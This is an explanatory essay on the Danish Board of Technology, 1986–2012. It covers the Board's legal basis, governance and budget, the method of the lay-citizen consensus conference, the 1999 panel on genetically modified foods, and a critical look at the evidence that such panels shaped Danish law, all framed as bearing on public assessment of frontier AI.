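# The Danish Board of Technology and public technology assessment: the record and what it implies for frontier AI

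## What is participatory technology assessment, and how did Denmark come to have a board for it?

The Danish Board of Technology was a public body that assessed new technologies for Denmark's parliament and people from 1986 until parliament abolished it in 2012. A private non-profit foundation, called Democracy X since 2024, took over its staff and projects. The Board became known abroad for the consensus conference, in which a panel of usually 12 to 16 lay citizens prepares questions, hears experts in public and writes a joint document of conclusions. The Board's record bears on whether a state should keep a standing, publicly funded body that repeatedly assesses frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and gives lay citizens a part in the judgement.

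### Assessment for parliaments

Technology assessment is the organised study of what a technology may do to society, done to inform decisions about that technology. Besides asking whether a genetically modified crop will grow, as a plant breeder would, an assessor asks who bears the loss if it spreads to a neighbour's field and who should make the final decision on planting it. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012), a comparison of European assessment bodies, treats technology assessment as a loose practice rather than a science of its own. Its practitioners borrow from policy analysis, risk assessment, ethics and cultural studies, and they believe, or at least hope, that people can anticipate some of a technology's effects.

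Technology assessment may be done for an engineer, a ministry, the general public or a legislature. A parliamentary technology-assessment office does it for a legislature, either inside it or under an arrangement with it. In France and Finland, a committee of members leads the work and calls in experts. The British and German parliaments have a dedicated office or unit, which may be an outside scientific institute under contract. Denmark, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway chose independent institutes at some distance from parliament, which also had the task of stimulating public debate. The offices share experience through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network.

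The idea of such an office came from the United States, where Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and kept it until 1995. OTA's staff wrote long expert reports, mostly on topics assigned by Congress. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Sclove (2010) praises the reports' rigour and the review process that kept them non-partisan. He also notes that a report typically took two years, which was too slow for some members of Congress. He argues that the reports could make policy analysis seem objective, although choosing what to study and how always involves someone's values, and that OTA never developed a way to include the informed views of laypeople.

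### Assessment by citizens

In participatory technology assessment, lay citizens or affected groups do part of the assessment themselves. A body can do participatory and parliamentary assessment at once, as the Danish Board did, because "parliamentary" refers to whom the work is done for. Unlike respondents to an opinion poll, participants study the matter before they give a view. There is no single procedure. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) describes a collection of methods that is still growing and dates their rise to the 1980s, when Danish and Dutch assessment bodies faced demands for peace, sustainability and a more deliberative democracy.

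Sclove argues first that people who must live with a technology have a democratic right to a say in it. He also argues that lay groups are good at spelling out the moral values at stake, that they know things about daily life which experts leave out, and that they can finish in 2 to 12 months. He would keep the experts, since a lay panel needs them to inform it. Sclove writes as an advocate. He initiated the first American adaptation of a Danish consensus conference, in 1997, and wrote his report to win support for a new American institution. His claim about rights is a matter of principle, but his claims about values and knowledge need evidence from actual panels.

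### Why Denmark acted in the 1980s

Danes had argued about technology for more than a decade before parliament set up a technology board. Workers went on strike against new production technology, a popular movement fought nuclear power, and employees worried about what computers would do to their workplaces. A technology agreement gave workers a say in how new equipment was introduced, and the country abandoned nuclear power after a long and heated debate. Universities already assessed technologies, mainly for industry and the trade unions. According to Ganzevles and van Est, two 1984 reports for the Ministry of Industry outlined a broader way to make decisions about technology, in which careful assessment would come first and interest organisations, companies and the general public would take part.

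Concern about biotechnology also led to calls for public debate. According to Horst (2010), reproductive biotechnology became controversial in Denmark at the start of the 1980s, a few years after the birth of the first IVF baby, and policy makers and opinion leaders commonly thought it needed thorough public debate. Her paper, *Collective Closure*, traces both the Board, created in 1986, and the Danish Council of Ethics, created in 1987, to these calls. Both had a legal duty to stimulate public debate.

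Genetically modified organisms caused a separate dispute, and in 1986 the Danish parliament, the Folketing, passed a law that amounted to a ban on releasing them. According to Toft's *Denmark* (1996), legislation alone could not establish public trust, so parliament also paid for an information campaign from 1987 to 1990. The new Board was to help with this work. A committee amendment printed by the Folketing set aside DKK 3 million for information and technology assessment in 1987, which the Board was to administer with the national council for adult education as its partner.

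The idea probably didn't begin with biotechnology, though. In January 1981, Lone Dybkjær of the Social Liberal Party and three party colleagues had already proposed an independent "technology academy". Their bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om et teknologiakademi* (1981), concerned the social consequences of technological development in general. The academy would have lasted five years and had 17 members, elected by the Folketing from outside its own membership. The disputes over embryos and genes seem to have made the proposal urgent.

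Public debate, the remedy Danish politicians chose, had a long history in the country. N. F. S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest, poet and politician, believed citizens could reach consensus by deliberating about their shared life. Danes associate him with *folkeoplysning*, the popular enlightenment or adult education that became a movement in his century. Horst (2012), in *Deliberation, Dialogue or Dissemination*, calls his teachings an important factor in the founding of both the Board and the Council of Ethics. In this tradition, citizens have a moral right to question authorities and to answer expert testimony with everyday experience. Critics later drew on the same distrust of elites to argue for closing both bodies.

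The balance of parties in the Folketing explains the timing better than Grundtvig's influence does, since he had been dead for over a century. A Conservative-Liberal coalition governed without a majority and left some room for opposition initiatives. In an interview for *TA Practices in Europe*, Steen Gade of the Socialist People's Party described how he, Dybkjær and the Social Democrat Ritt Bjerregaard used that room. He said all three drew deep inspiration from OTA and from developments in the Netherlands. Bjerregaard met a lot of opposition in the trade unions, and industry was sceptical too.

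Horst examined 104 opinion pieces on biotechnology that four Danish newspapers printed between 1997 and 2001, and sorted them by the view of social order behind each argument. She found wide agreement that public debate was good, but conflicting expectations of what it should achieve. She concludes that public debate will never be a way to solve such controversies. If she is right, a board of this kind should not expect to end a dispute, and it would be unfair to judge one by whether it did.

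### From a trial to a permanent board

The founders wanted different things. According to the account in Ganzevles and van Est, the Social Democrats and the trade unions wanted an expert tool, directed by parliament, to counterbalance the government and its civil servants, much as Congress used OTA. The Social Liberals supported this but gave more weight to non-partisan assessment and public enlightenment. Three members of the Board's staff helped to write that account long after the events, and the parliamentary papers do not fully match it. In Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om teknologivurdering* (1985), the Social Democrats asked for a 15-member council under a ministry, with a minister appointing every member, which would have made it a weak counterweight to the government.

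Their proposal was one of three on technology assessment in that session, a Social Democratic speaker recalled when the chamber took up Dybkjær's new bill for the second time (Folketinget, 1985). Dybkjær's bill led to Act no. 272 of 6 June 1985, and the Board, then called *Teknologinævnet*, was established in 1986. Its tasks were to promote public debate on new technology and to widen the knowledge behind parliament's decisions. A committee of nine members of parliament supervised it, a board of fifteen managed strategy and money, and a secretariat of five did the work. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the Board was also expected in its founding years to build on the action research of the late 1970s and early 1980s, a kind of social science in which researchers work on a problem with the people it affects.

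The Act was an experiment and set a deadline for its own revision. Early in 1988 the founders asked for more time, and their bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988), moved the deadline from the 1988–89 session to 1989–90 at the latest. The Conservatives saw no good reason to wait. In November the right-wing Progress Party proposed abolishing the Board in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988). Bertel Haarder, the minister for education and research, was not enthusiastic about the Board either. But the three governing parties had agreed that spring to improve it rather than close it, and he said in the debate that something better might yet come of it, perhaps with the help of American experience (Folketinget, 1988). The Board continued under a series of time-limited laws, and its secretariat grew from five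 people to thirteen.

An evaluation in 1993 led to the permanent law. When the Folketing first debated it on 19 January 1995, the Social Democrat Poul Andersen said that there had been a great need for the Board's work and that its consensus conferences had been a particular success, but that tight steering by the nine-member committee had not proved optimal (Folketinget 1995). The new law therefore removed the committee and moved the Board's administrative tie to the research ministry. *TA Practices in Europe* also gives a constitutional reason for the change, which is that the Folketing should not have institutions directly attached to it because Denmark separates the executive from the legislature. The Board's Danish name changed to *Teknologirådet*, while its English name stayed the same.

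### The Act of 1995

Act no. 375 of 14 June 1995 took effect on 1 August that year. It is short, and the bill that later repealed it, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), reprints all thirteen sections in an annex. Section 1 made the Board a self-governing institution with four purposes:

- to follow technological development;
- to carry out studies and overall assessments of what technology makes possible and what it does to society and to the individual citizen;
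- to arrange independent technology assessment;
- to pass on the results to the Folketing, to other political decision-makers and to the Danish population, in order to support a popular debate on technology.

The Board read "technology" broadly. Its projects dealt with nanotechnology, genetically modified plants and medicines, but also with traffic, housing, working conditions and integration.

The legal basis for lay panels is a single subsection, which let the Board choose its own methods, with emphasis on those that bring individual representatives of the population directly into the assessments. The word "individual" is important because trade unions, employers and other organisations already had seats elsewhere in the structure. The subsection encouraged these methods but did not require them, so the Board could still use expert groups and parliamentary hearings where they suited the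 topic better.

A chair and ten members governed the Board. The research minister appointed all eleven but had a free choice of only four, including the chair. The remaining seven seats went to nominees of the following bodies:

| Nominating body | Seats |
|---|---|
| Council for adult education | 1 |
| Confederation of salaried employees and civil servants | 1 |
| Confederation of trade unions | 1 |
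| Employers' confederation | 1 |
| Business development council | 1 |
| Associations of municipalities and counties, jointly | 1 |
| State research councils, jointly | 1 |

Members served for three years and could serve one more term. No member of the Folketing could sit on the governing board, a rule Dybkjær had wanted for her academy in 1981.

The Board of Technology had a council of up to 50 representatives alongside its governing board. The main union confederation and the employers' confederation had five seats each. Consumers, conservationists, farmers, disabled people's organisations, the banks and the folk high schools (residential schools for adults in Grundtvig's tradition) had one each. The ministry could add up to nine people, chosen mainly for their knowledge or use of modern technology. The council met twice a year to discuss current issues, suggest projects and go over finished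 ones, but it could not decide the programme.

Section 4 gave the governing board the power to choose topics. The Folketing and the government could propose a topic but not order one, which gave the Board a freedom that OTA had largely lacked. Staff also contacted members of parliament directly. Lars Klüver, the Board's director, told the interviewers for *TA Practices in Europe* that he believed no other governmental organisation in Denmark could do so without going through a minister.

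In return, the Board had to give the Folketing and the public a yearly report, and the minister and the national auditors supervised its work. Nothing in the law's thirteen sections required anyone to reply to that report or to a lay panel's conclusions. Funding was the weakest point in the Board's independence. Under section 9, the Folketing set the grant each year in the Finance Act, so a majority that could not dictate the Board's agenda could still decide how much of it the Board could carry out.

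### The Board's means

The Board had a small budget. Its state grant for 2011 was DKK 10.5 million (about €1.4 million), roughly half of its total turnover, which was just over DKK 20 million according to Folketinget's *Beretning om Fonden Teknologirådet* (2014), a committee report on the later foundation. The other half came from outside work, which the Board had deliberately sought for about ten years. Its clients included municipalities, regions, government agencies, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Around 2012 the secretariat consisted of a director, nine project managers, five technical and administrative staff and between five and ten assistants, most of them students.

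Client funding did not pay for the same work as the grant. Two members of the Folketing, whose note forms the annex to the 2014 report, judged that Danish charitable foundations could not pay for enough of the work the grant had supported, and that outside funding therefore could not sustain enough activity of direct use to politicians. The turnover also excludes unpaid work. The foundation told the two members that researchers and interest groups gave large amounts of time to the Board's projects for free because the Board was independent and had a connection to parliament, and because they saw it as a way to get their knowledge into political decisions.

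## How does a consensus conference work?

The Board adapted the consensus conference, its best-known method, from medicine. *The issue of framing and consensus conferences* (2001) recounts that in 1976 the United States Congress became alarmed at how fast health care costs were rising. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, responded with the consensus development conference, at which a panel hears evidence on a medical technology in public and then writes a joint statement about it. The Board kept much of this format but filled the panel with lay people.

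### The medical version

The Danish Medical Research Council and the Danish Hospital Institute, a non-profit body with some public funding, brought the format to Denmark in 1983 with a conference on the early detection of breast cancer. Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark* records six such conferences by early 1989, on subjects from tooth decay to senile dementia. A planning committee spent six to ten months preparing each one. It wrote the main questions and chose the experts, who were mostly doctors, and the panel that would question them. The panel consisted of doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patient representatives.

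Two weeks before the conference, the panel received abstracts of the experts' papers. On the first day it listened to about 15 papers in front of an audience of around 150, most of them medical professionals. That evening it drew up further questions, which it put to the experts the next morning. It then withdrew to write its statement and worked into the night. On the third morning it presented the statement, changing it only to correct factual errors. One conference cost DKK 300,000 to 350,000 in 1989, or about $50,000, including staff, overheads and printing. The planners, panellists and experts worked without a fee.

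The experts sometimes disliked the result. The panel at the breast cancer conference would not recommend general mammography screening because it found no evidence of clinical efficacy, while the experts who had testified held the opposite view. So consensus conferences already had experts give evidence and others judge it before they used lay panels.

The Board held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. In *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, Hendriks (2005) calls the Danish change to the American model radical. The Danish version was meant to fulfil the Board's duty to stimulate public debate and to help policy makers better understand the social setting of a new technology.

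Lay people need time to learn a subject, so the Board added two preparatory weekends. It also let the panel write the main questions and help choose the experts, which the planners had controlled in the medical version. This control probably matters as much as the change of membership, since a panel that writes its own questions can give patents or labelling as much time as toxicity.

In *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, Klüver (1998) discussed a 1992 lay panel on animal biotechnology. He argued that lay people can judge such questions as well as an ethicist could, and that they have a political credibility a single academic can never get. Klüver worked for the Board, so his praise for the panel's work needs outside support, but his point about credibility explains what politicians might get from a lay panel that they would not get from an expert report.

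Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, instead traces the Danish method to a consensus conference model at OTA. Jorgensen named the NIH as the source, and his account is more reliable because he described the Danish programme while it was running.

### The timetable

A practitioners' manual available from UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, describes the procedure month by month. Most of its account comes from an unpublished paper by Einsiedel and Eastlick, so it describes recommended practice and not necessarily what the Board did each time.

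| When | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A year before | A planning group forms and sets the scope | Organisers and planning group |
| 4 to 6 months before | Recruitment of the lay panel and a facilitator; start of a list of experts | Organisers |
| 3 months before | Briefing material goes to the panel | Organisers and planning group |
| 2 months before | First weekend: learning, draft questions | Organisers plan the agenda; the panel drafts the questions |
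| 1 month before | Second weekend: final questions, choice of experts | The panel, with help from organisers and planning group |
| Conference | Hearings, writing, presentation | The panel |
| 1 month after | Printing and distribution | Organisers |

A faster version takes about seven months. Hendriks puts preparation at 6 to 18 months, depending on the project's complexity. Health Canada's public involvement toolkit gives a minimum of three to four months for the whole process. The panel meets for about eight days over roughly three months.

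### Topic, planning group and panel

The Board's governing board chose topics once a year. According to Heierbacher's draft case study *The Danish Board of Technology*, from around 2002, the Board asked members of parliament, organisations, businesses and citizens for ideas and received well over 100. The governing board picked 20, and staff wrote a two-page report on each, covering what others were already doing about it and whether the Board's methods would help. The governing board then chose six or seven. For the 2002 programme, it chose six topics from 172 suggestions.

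Members of parliament could ask for a conference, and Hamlett's *Consensus Conferences* describes them doing so several months before they had to deal with an issue. But Heierbacher found that parliament did not usually initiate the Board's projects.

The Board typically held only one or two consensus conferences a year and used other methods for most projects. By its own description, it looked for topics that were current, had clear limits, needed expert knowledge and involved unsettled attitudes. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* reproduces that description and lists the 22 conferences held by September 2002, on subjects ranging from gene technology to fishing and road pricing.

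In the manual's version, the planning group, which some writers call an advisory or oversight committee, has five or six members, who may be scientists, regulators, policy makers, company staff or campaigners. The organisers choose them for their knowledge and differing views, and they speak for themselves, not their employers. Members check that the briefing material is relevant and neutral, list suitable experts and approve the conference programme. Hamlett adds that they monitor the selection of the panel to prevent deliberate or accidental bias. Hendriks warns that giving interest groups seats makes the procedure more open to partisan influence, but she also reports that groups that help with the planning can come to value the process.

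Recruitment starts with a random draw. The Board's description gives the example of inviting 1,000 adults, while Participedia and the manual both give the number as 2,000. Invitees who want to take part write to the Board about themselves and their motives. From a pool of 120 to 150 applicants, the Board selects 14 people who differ in age, gender, education, occupation and home region. On Participedia's figures, only one in 13 to 17 invitees applies.

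A panel this small cannot be a statistical sample of the population, as *Consensus conference*, a guide from the British participation charity Involve, points out. In *The Consensus Conference*, Klüver (2025) claims that the panel is widely diverse, not that it is representative. Panellists are not paid, but the organisers cover expenses such as travel, accommodation and child care.

### The preparatory weekends

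Before the first weekend, the panel receives introductory material on the subject, which the planning group has checked. The manual advises organisers to present all sides of the issue and not to expect every panellist to read all the material. The panel can ask for more information at any time between meetings.

The organisers control the agenda at the first weekend. They explain the topic and the procedure, and some experts may attend to help the panel understand the issues. The panellists get to know each other, identify their main concerns, draft questions and set the agenda for the second weekend, when they should run as much of the meeting as they are comfortable running. A professional facilitator, who should not be an expert on the topic, guides this gradual handover. Some organisers have opened the first weekend with a discussion of the panellists' core values. According to the manual,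 some people may resist this because they don't want to reveal their most personal beliefs to a group they have just met.

By the end of the second weekend, the panel should have reduced its list to one or two main questions in each area. The next step is to choose experts to answer them. Hendriks writes that the panel selects speakers from a list, while the Board says that the panel takes part in the choice. According to the manual, a panel that knows what kind of expert it wants but has no names can leave the search to the staff. The prepared list seldom meets all the panel's wishes, so staff have about a month to find and brief the additional experts.

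The citizens on a consensus conference panel controlled the questions and the final document, but they had less power at the start. The governing board chose the subject, the organisers selected the panellists, and the planning group shaped their first reading. The panel's choice of experts also depended heavily on whom the staff knew and could persuade to come. Klüver (2025) therefore overstates the panel's power at the start in writing that citizens control all phases, including the framing of the topic.

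### The public conference

On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answer the questions they received in advance. They cover financial, biological, legal, social and ethical aspects, and should include both supporters and critics of the technology. Presentations and cross-examination can last six to eight hours. The audience only watches on this day. In the evening the panel meets alone to decide which questions the experts have left unanswered.

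The next morning, the panel puts its remaining questions to individual experts, and the audience can usually ask questions too. The panel then withdraws with the facilitator and a scribe to write its conclusions. It discusses a full draft late in the evening, and smaller groups then refine the answers. The work often lasts into the early hours. Panellists aim for wording that everyone accepts. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) distinguishes this from a majority vote or a negotiation because the participants are supposed to reach a shared understanding by deliberating. The facilitator has to encourage a tired panel while making sure the conclusions remain its own.

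On the last day the panel presents the document to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts may clear up misunderstandings and correct factual errors, but they cannot change the panel's attitudes or recommendations. Hendriks notes that at some conferences the speakers also have a right of reply, after which the panel may revise its report.

A consensus conference is usually described as lasting three days, but the Board also ran a four-day version, from Friday to Monday, which left most of an extra day for writing. It used this version for a conference on gene therapy at Det Ny Teater in Copenhagen in September 1995. The report, *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (Danish Board of Technology, 1995), contains the panel's conclusions and the experts' papers. The Board sent such reports to members of parliament. Under Health Canada's toolkit, policy makers are also expected to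 report publicly on how they used the results, which goes further than the Danish Act.

### What it cost

A lay conference must have cost more than the medical kind, because the Board also had to pay for invitations, two weekend courses and the panel's expenses. Heierbacher puts the Board's annual state grant at about DKK 13 million, of which a third went to technology assessment. Divided among six or seven projects, that third comes to roughly DKK 620,000 to 720,000 each. A consensus conference may well have cost more than the average project, and the Board may have paid for some of it from its separate share for public education. Staff time was probably the largest expense, as it is for citizens' juries, a similar method in which a small group of citizens hears witnesses, according to the UNU-CRIS manual.

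### Genetically modified foods, March 1999

The conference on genetically modified foods ran from Friday 12 to Monday 15 March 1999. Supermarkets were selling more of these foods, but Danes remained sceptical of them. The Board asked a lay panel why, and how Denmark should deal with the technology. The panel had 14 members, seven women and seven men judging by their names. Five lived in or around Aarhus, Denmark's second city, and two in suburbs of Copenhagen.

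The final document, available in Italian as the Danish Board of Technology's *Documento finale della Conferenza di Consenso sui cibi geneticamente modificati* (1999), lists 13 experts. Five came from universities and research institutes, three from government agencies, two from the environmental groups Greenpeace and NOAH, and one each from the Consumer Council and the organic farming association. The only company representative was the head of patents at the food company Danisco Ingredients.

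The panel put ten main questions, most of them with several parts:

1. How far does the production of these foods alter natural cycles, and can anyone reverse unwanted effects?
2. What are the consequences for the environment, and who will do independent research on them?
3. How does eating these foods affect the human body?
4. How can society prevent a few companies from controlling the market, and what happens to developing countries?
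5. How can approval and inspection be independent and competent?
6. How will consumers get clear information and labels?
7. What should the law contain on liability, inspection and penalties?
8. What do consumers gain, and will they still be able to choose other food?
9. Which values should guide research and production, and are patents on altered plants and animals ethically acceptable?
10. How should ethics enter the approval process?

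Only the first three are mainly questions for natural scientists. The rest concern power, law, choice and values.

The panel wrote an assessment for each question and, in most cases, recommendations. Its first assessment was that producing genetically modified food certainly alters natural cycles, but that the experts strongly disagreed about how much and how dangerously. Some expected new and irreversible changes, with a risk of grave damage. Others thought nature would discard unwanted genes and repair itself. The panel judged that the dispute was ideological as well as scientific, which made it difficult to reach a sound conclusion at the time. It therefore recommended measures that would be useful whichever side was right, such as gene and seed banks, registration of growing sites and a strict separation of organic from genetically modified production.

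Several answers on the environment were also incomplete. Some modified crops carry a gene for Bt toxin, an insecticide that occurs naturally in a soil bacterium, and the panel could not establish how much toxin the crops produced. It reasoned that the case for growing them in Denmark would be weaker if they produced more toxin than farmers normally sprayed as pesticide. It expected no general fall in pesticide use from switching to such crops at that time. It asked for monitoring over, for example, seven years, followed by a new decision on whether cultivation was still acceptable.

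The panel was more measured about the health risks. It named poisoning, allergic reactions, changes in nutritional value and antibiotic resistance as the most likely risks, but found it hard to tell whether they were greater than with other new foods. The experts saw no current effect on fertility or the immune system. The panel recommended a wide safety margin and a separate decision on each product, based on data that included animal feeding tests.

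The panel saw a few large suppliers selling both a crop and the pesticide it resisted, and holding patents on "traitor" genes, which let a company control a plant's traits or fertility. It wanted a ban on the commercial use of such genes, a five-year limit on patents and free use of the technology for developing countries. It did not accept that the technology alone would end hunger, because it thought food shortages came mainly from poor distribution.

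The panel proposed licences of at most seven years, to be withdrawn if a company broke the rules. It wanted producers to be liable for damage to health or the environment. Since it would often be hard to prove who had caused the damage, all producers should also pay into a compensation fund. The panel saw no reason to doubt the independence of the Danish authorities and accepted companies' internal controls as long as these stayed open to scrutiny. But Denmark had handled so few applications that the panel could not say whether Danish procedures were good enough.

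The panel's broadest demand was that authorities give ethics as much weight as technical matters when deciding on an application. Companies would have to explain what their product was useful for, and a new council on gene ethics would take part in approvals. The panel also wanted labels to state whether producers had used gene technology at any stage. EU rules at the time covered only modifications that a test could detect in the product.

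The panel found few or no direct advantages for consumers at the time, though it thought some might come later. Gakhal and Chen (2020), in *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods*, say the panel supported very strict regulation but not a complete ban. That summary is fair for genetically modified food in general, but it leaves out the ban on traitor genes.

The disagreements in the document are almost all between experts. The project manager explains in the introduction that the document contains the assessments and recommendations on which the panel could agree, so any point that divided the 14 members would not appear. According to Folketingstidende (1999), the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker for the government told the Folketing on 25 March, ten days after the conference, that the conference was the latest example of public interest and engagement in the subject.

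### Scenario workshops

A consensus conference produces a judgement. The Board used another method, the scenario workshop, for problems that need a plan several groups will carry out together. The Technical University of Denmark's *Scenario workshop methodology* dates a project on the method from October 1991 and lists the Board, Roskilde University and the European Commission among the partners.

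The workshop brings together citizens, policy makers, business representatives and experts. They start from a problem they all recognise and look for a solution, as Birgit Jæger explains in *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (2001). The organisers write four scenarios in advance, each describing a different way to solve the problem. The scenarios give the participants something concrete to discuss and criticise.

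*Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (Andersen and Jæger, 1999) describes the citizens at a consensus conference as a panel that sets the agenda. In a scenario workshop, by contrast, citizens exchange knowledge and experience with the other groups, develop common visions with them and help produce a plan of action.

The scenario workshop therefore suits practical, often local problems, where the people who must act can take part. The Technical University of Denmark held one on wastewater management in May 1997. In 1998 Eurocities, a network of European cities, introduced the method for local discussions of a sustainable future. Residents, engineers and officials can agree that a town must deal with its wastewater and still want different systems.

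The consensus conference is better suited than the scenario workshop to a national dispute over whether to accept a technology and on what terms. Genetically modified food was such a dispute, and the parties did not even agree on how serious the problem was. In a consensus conference, citizens write a document that officials and companies cannot edit, whereas in a scenario workshop they have to agree on a plan with those groups.

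## Did the conferences change Danish policy?

A lay panel's conclusions had no legal force, yet supporters of the method often credit Danish panels with changing the law. Sclove gives three examples, all from conferences in the late 1980s. The Folketing kept genetically modified animals out of a state research programme, banned the irradiation of all food except dry spices, and limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance. The evidence of a panel's influence is strongest for the research programme, but no one can prove that the Folketing would have decided differently without a panel in any of the three cases.

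### Kinds of effect

People who argue about whether the conferences had an effect often mean different things by the word. The Europäische Akademie (2004), a German research institute, tried to sort these meanings out in the TAMI project (*Technology Assessment: Methods and Impact*), which it organised with partners from across Europe, including the Danish Board. The group defined impact as any change in what the relevant people know, think or do in a public debate on technology.

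That gives three kinds of effect: on knowledge, on attitudes and on action. The group then asked whether each effect concerned the technology itself, the people in dispute over it or the policy. The resulting grid has nine cells, simplified here:

| | Knowledge | Attitudes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Policy makers see the technical options and their consequences | A new subject enters political or public debate | Parliament sets a new aim or orders further study |
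| Society | Policy makers understand who disagrees and why | Opponents rethink their positions or start to trust each other | Officials bring more groups into decisions |
| Policy | Policy makers learn how existing policies perform | Debate takes in more options, and people accept it as fair | Parliament passes a law or rules out an alternative |

These effects need not come in order. An official may change her mind while helping to define the problem, months before a panel writes anything. The group thought an assessment was much more likely to add to knowledge than to change a decision. Earlier studies, based on interviews with assessors and policy makers, had found the same. Policy makers came away with a different sense of what a problem involved and which parts were urgent, but they seldom used the results directly to decide what to do.

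The Europäische Akademie also distinguishes impact from success and resonance. An assessment is a success if the client finds it helpful, and it has resonance if anyone visibly reacts to it, for example by mentioning it in a newspaper. Poul Andersen's praise for the conferences in the Folketing in 1995 was a sign of success, and the government speaker's mention of the 1999 conference ten days after it ended was resonance, but neither is evidence that anyone decided differently.

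According to the Danish Board of Technology's *TAMI*, a short summary of the project, the typology was meant to help assessors choose a method to suit the effect they want. It works well for that purpose, but it is a lenient way to judge past work. Technology assessors wrote it about their own profession, and Klüver co-wrote the chapter. Its definition of impact is so wide that a conference meets it by teaching one official something new. The last column is the relevant one for judging whether the conferences changed policy.

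Even there, agreement between a panel and a later law doesn't prove that the panel changed the law. Goodin and Dryzek's *Deliberative Impacts* includes market-testing a proposal and legitimising a policy among the ways a small citizens' panel can affect politics. Both are useful to a government that already knows what it wants, and in that case a panel might make a law easier to pass without changing its content.

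### Gene technology in industry and agriculture, 1987

The Board timed its first consensus conference to coincide with a parliamentary debate on gene technology. The panel's report dealt with ethics as well as risk. Parliament then voted to exclude animals from the 1987–1990 national research and development programme for gene technology. In *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, a study of how European states involved the public in assessing agricultural biotechnology, Levidow (2007) describes the vote as parliament accepting one of the panel's key recommendations.

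This is the best evidence of direct influence among the Danish cases. The panel made a specific request, and parliament voted on the same question after the conference. The 1986 ban covered the release of modified organisms into the environment, but researchers can work on modified animals indoors, so excluding animals from the programme went beyond existing law.

But the Folketing was already cautious. A "green" majority had imposed the ban, which allowed no release without sufficient knowledge of the ecological consequences. Environmental organisations had started the public debate before the Board entered it. NOAH, the Danish affiliate of Friends of the Earth, had issued booklets calling for legislation. It also received public money for the information campaign and held ten conferences of its own, on subjects including organic farming, animal welfare and biological warfare. Members who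 had just voted for one of the strictest rules on gene technology may have been wary of modified farm animals even without a lay panel.

The decision was also fairly narrow. It concerned what the state would fund over about four years and did not prohibit the research. By 1992 the Board was asking another panel what Denmark should accept in this field.

Levidow thinks the conference had a deeper effect on regulation through the wider debate. Between 1987 and 1990, the Board and the Danish Adult Education Association supported more than 500 local meetings, and organisers often invited environmental groups to speak. Trade unions later ran a programme with government money. Their teaching material included questions such as whether modified crops would relieve or worsen the problems of growing a single crop over large areas.

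Regulators later faced similar questions from the Folketing's environment committee, which scrutinised their judgements on modified crops, often using questions from environmental organisations. Danish representatives in turn proposed that EU-wide risk assessments should consider the crops' effects on farming and herbicide use. The dominant member states had tended to ignore the effects on herbicide use or assume they were harmless.

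This account is plausible, but people outside the consensus conference did most of the work it describes. The environmental organisations had their own publications, meetings and contacts in parliament, and the committee might have asked the same questions if the panel had never met. Levidow concludes that participation in Denmark held the government accountable for the criteria it used to regulate modified crops. Across Europe, he finds, such exercises did not hold governments accountable for which technologies they chose to develop. The Danish vote on animals seems to be an exception, since it was a choice about what to develop.

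### Food irradiation and the human genome, 1989

In 1989 the Board held a conference on food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill insects and microbes in food or make it keep longer. Parliament afterwards adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices, and Denmark kept to it in the following years.

The exception may have come from the panel weighing each use separately, since a parliament that simply disliked radiation probably wouldn't have made one, but officials or food scientists could easily have proposed it too. Spices often carry microbes, people eat them in small amounts, and heat treatment can spoil their flavour. The case for the panel's influence would be much stronger if the parties had planned before the conference to allow irradiation more widely. Sclove reports the outcome but not the parties' earlier positions.

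The other conference that year was about mapping the human genome. Genetic tests can indicate which diseases a person is likely to develop, and employers and insurers could use that information to turn people away. The law on genetic screening fits this subject, so it is reasonable to connect it to this conference. But Sclove attributes the law to the conferences of the late 1980s in general and gives no date for it in his summary.

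That makes the link weaker than in 1987, when parliament was voting on one research programme at a known time. Unions, employers, insurers and patients all had a strong interest in a law on genetic screening, and the Danish Council of Ethics may have influenced the law as much as the Board did.

### Genetically modified animals, 1992

The November 1992 panel on "technological animals" judged genetic engineering by its purpose. In an essay published by the Context Institute, an American non-profit organisation, Sclove reports that the panel found it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets but ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for human cancer. The panel also objected to designing animals to withstand industrial farming.

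The panel worried that patents on animals might encourage people to treat animals purely as objects, and eventually to see other people that way. Modified animals in the wild might displace other species or pass on unwanted traits, but the panel saw no appreciable ecological danger in fenced modified cows. It also supported freezing animals' sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity.

Sclove claims in the essay that these conclusions influenced later legislation, but he doesn't name a law. His 2010 report names the laws he credits to earlier conferences, but its example for 1992 is Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology firm that re-evaluated its research strategy after the panel condemned the farm uses and endorsed work on incurable diseases. Sclove also quotes a European industrialist who said that a more critical environment had helped product developers foresee objections and improve their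 products early.

A company has reason to pay attention to a panel's report, because a product may take a decade to develop and the report gives an early indication of what informed customers are likely to refuse. But a company can re-evaluate its strategy without changing it, and Sclove does not identify any project that Novo Nordisk started or dropped. Novo Nordisk sold medicines, so it also had commercial reasons to prefer medical uses. Klüver's claim about this panel's political credibility would be more convincing if a specific political decision supported it.

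### Gene therapy in 1995, and conferences with no known result

Sclove's examples of legislation include nothing from the September 1995 conference on gene therapy, which treats disease by altering genes in a patient's cells. But a conference can still matter by changing what its participants know. Experts told this panel that patents could not cover medical treatments, citing Danish patent practice. Citizens who fear that a company could own a cure have less reason to demand a new law once they hear that the existing rules prevent it.

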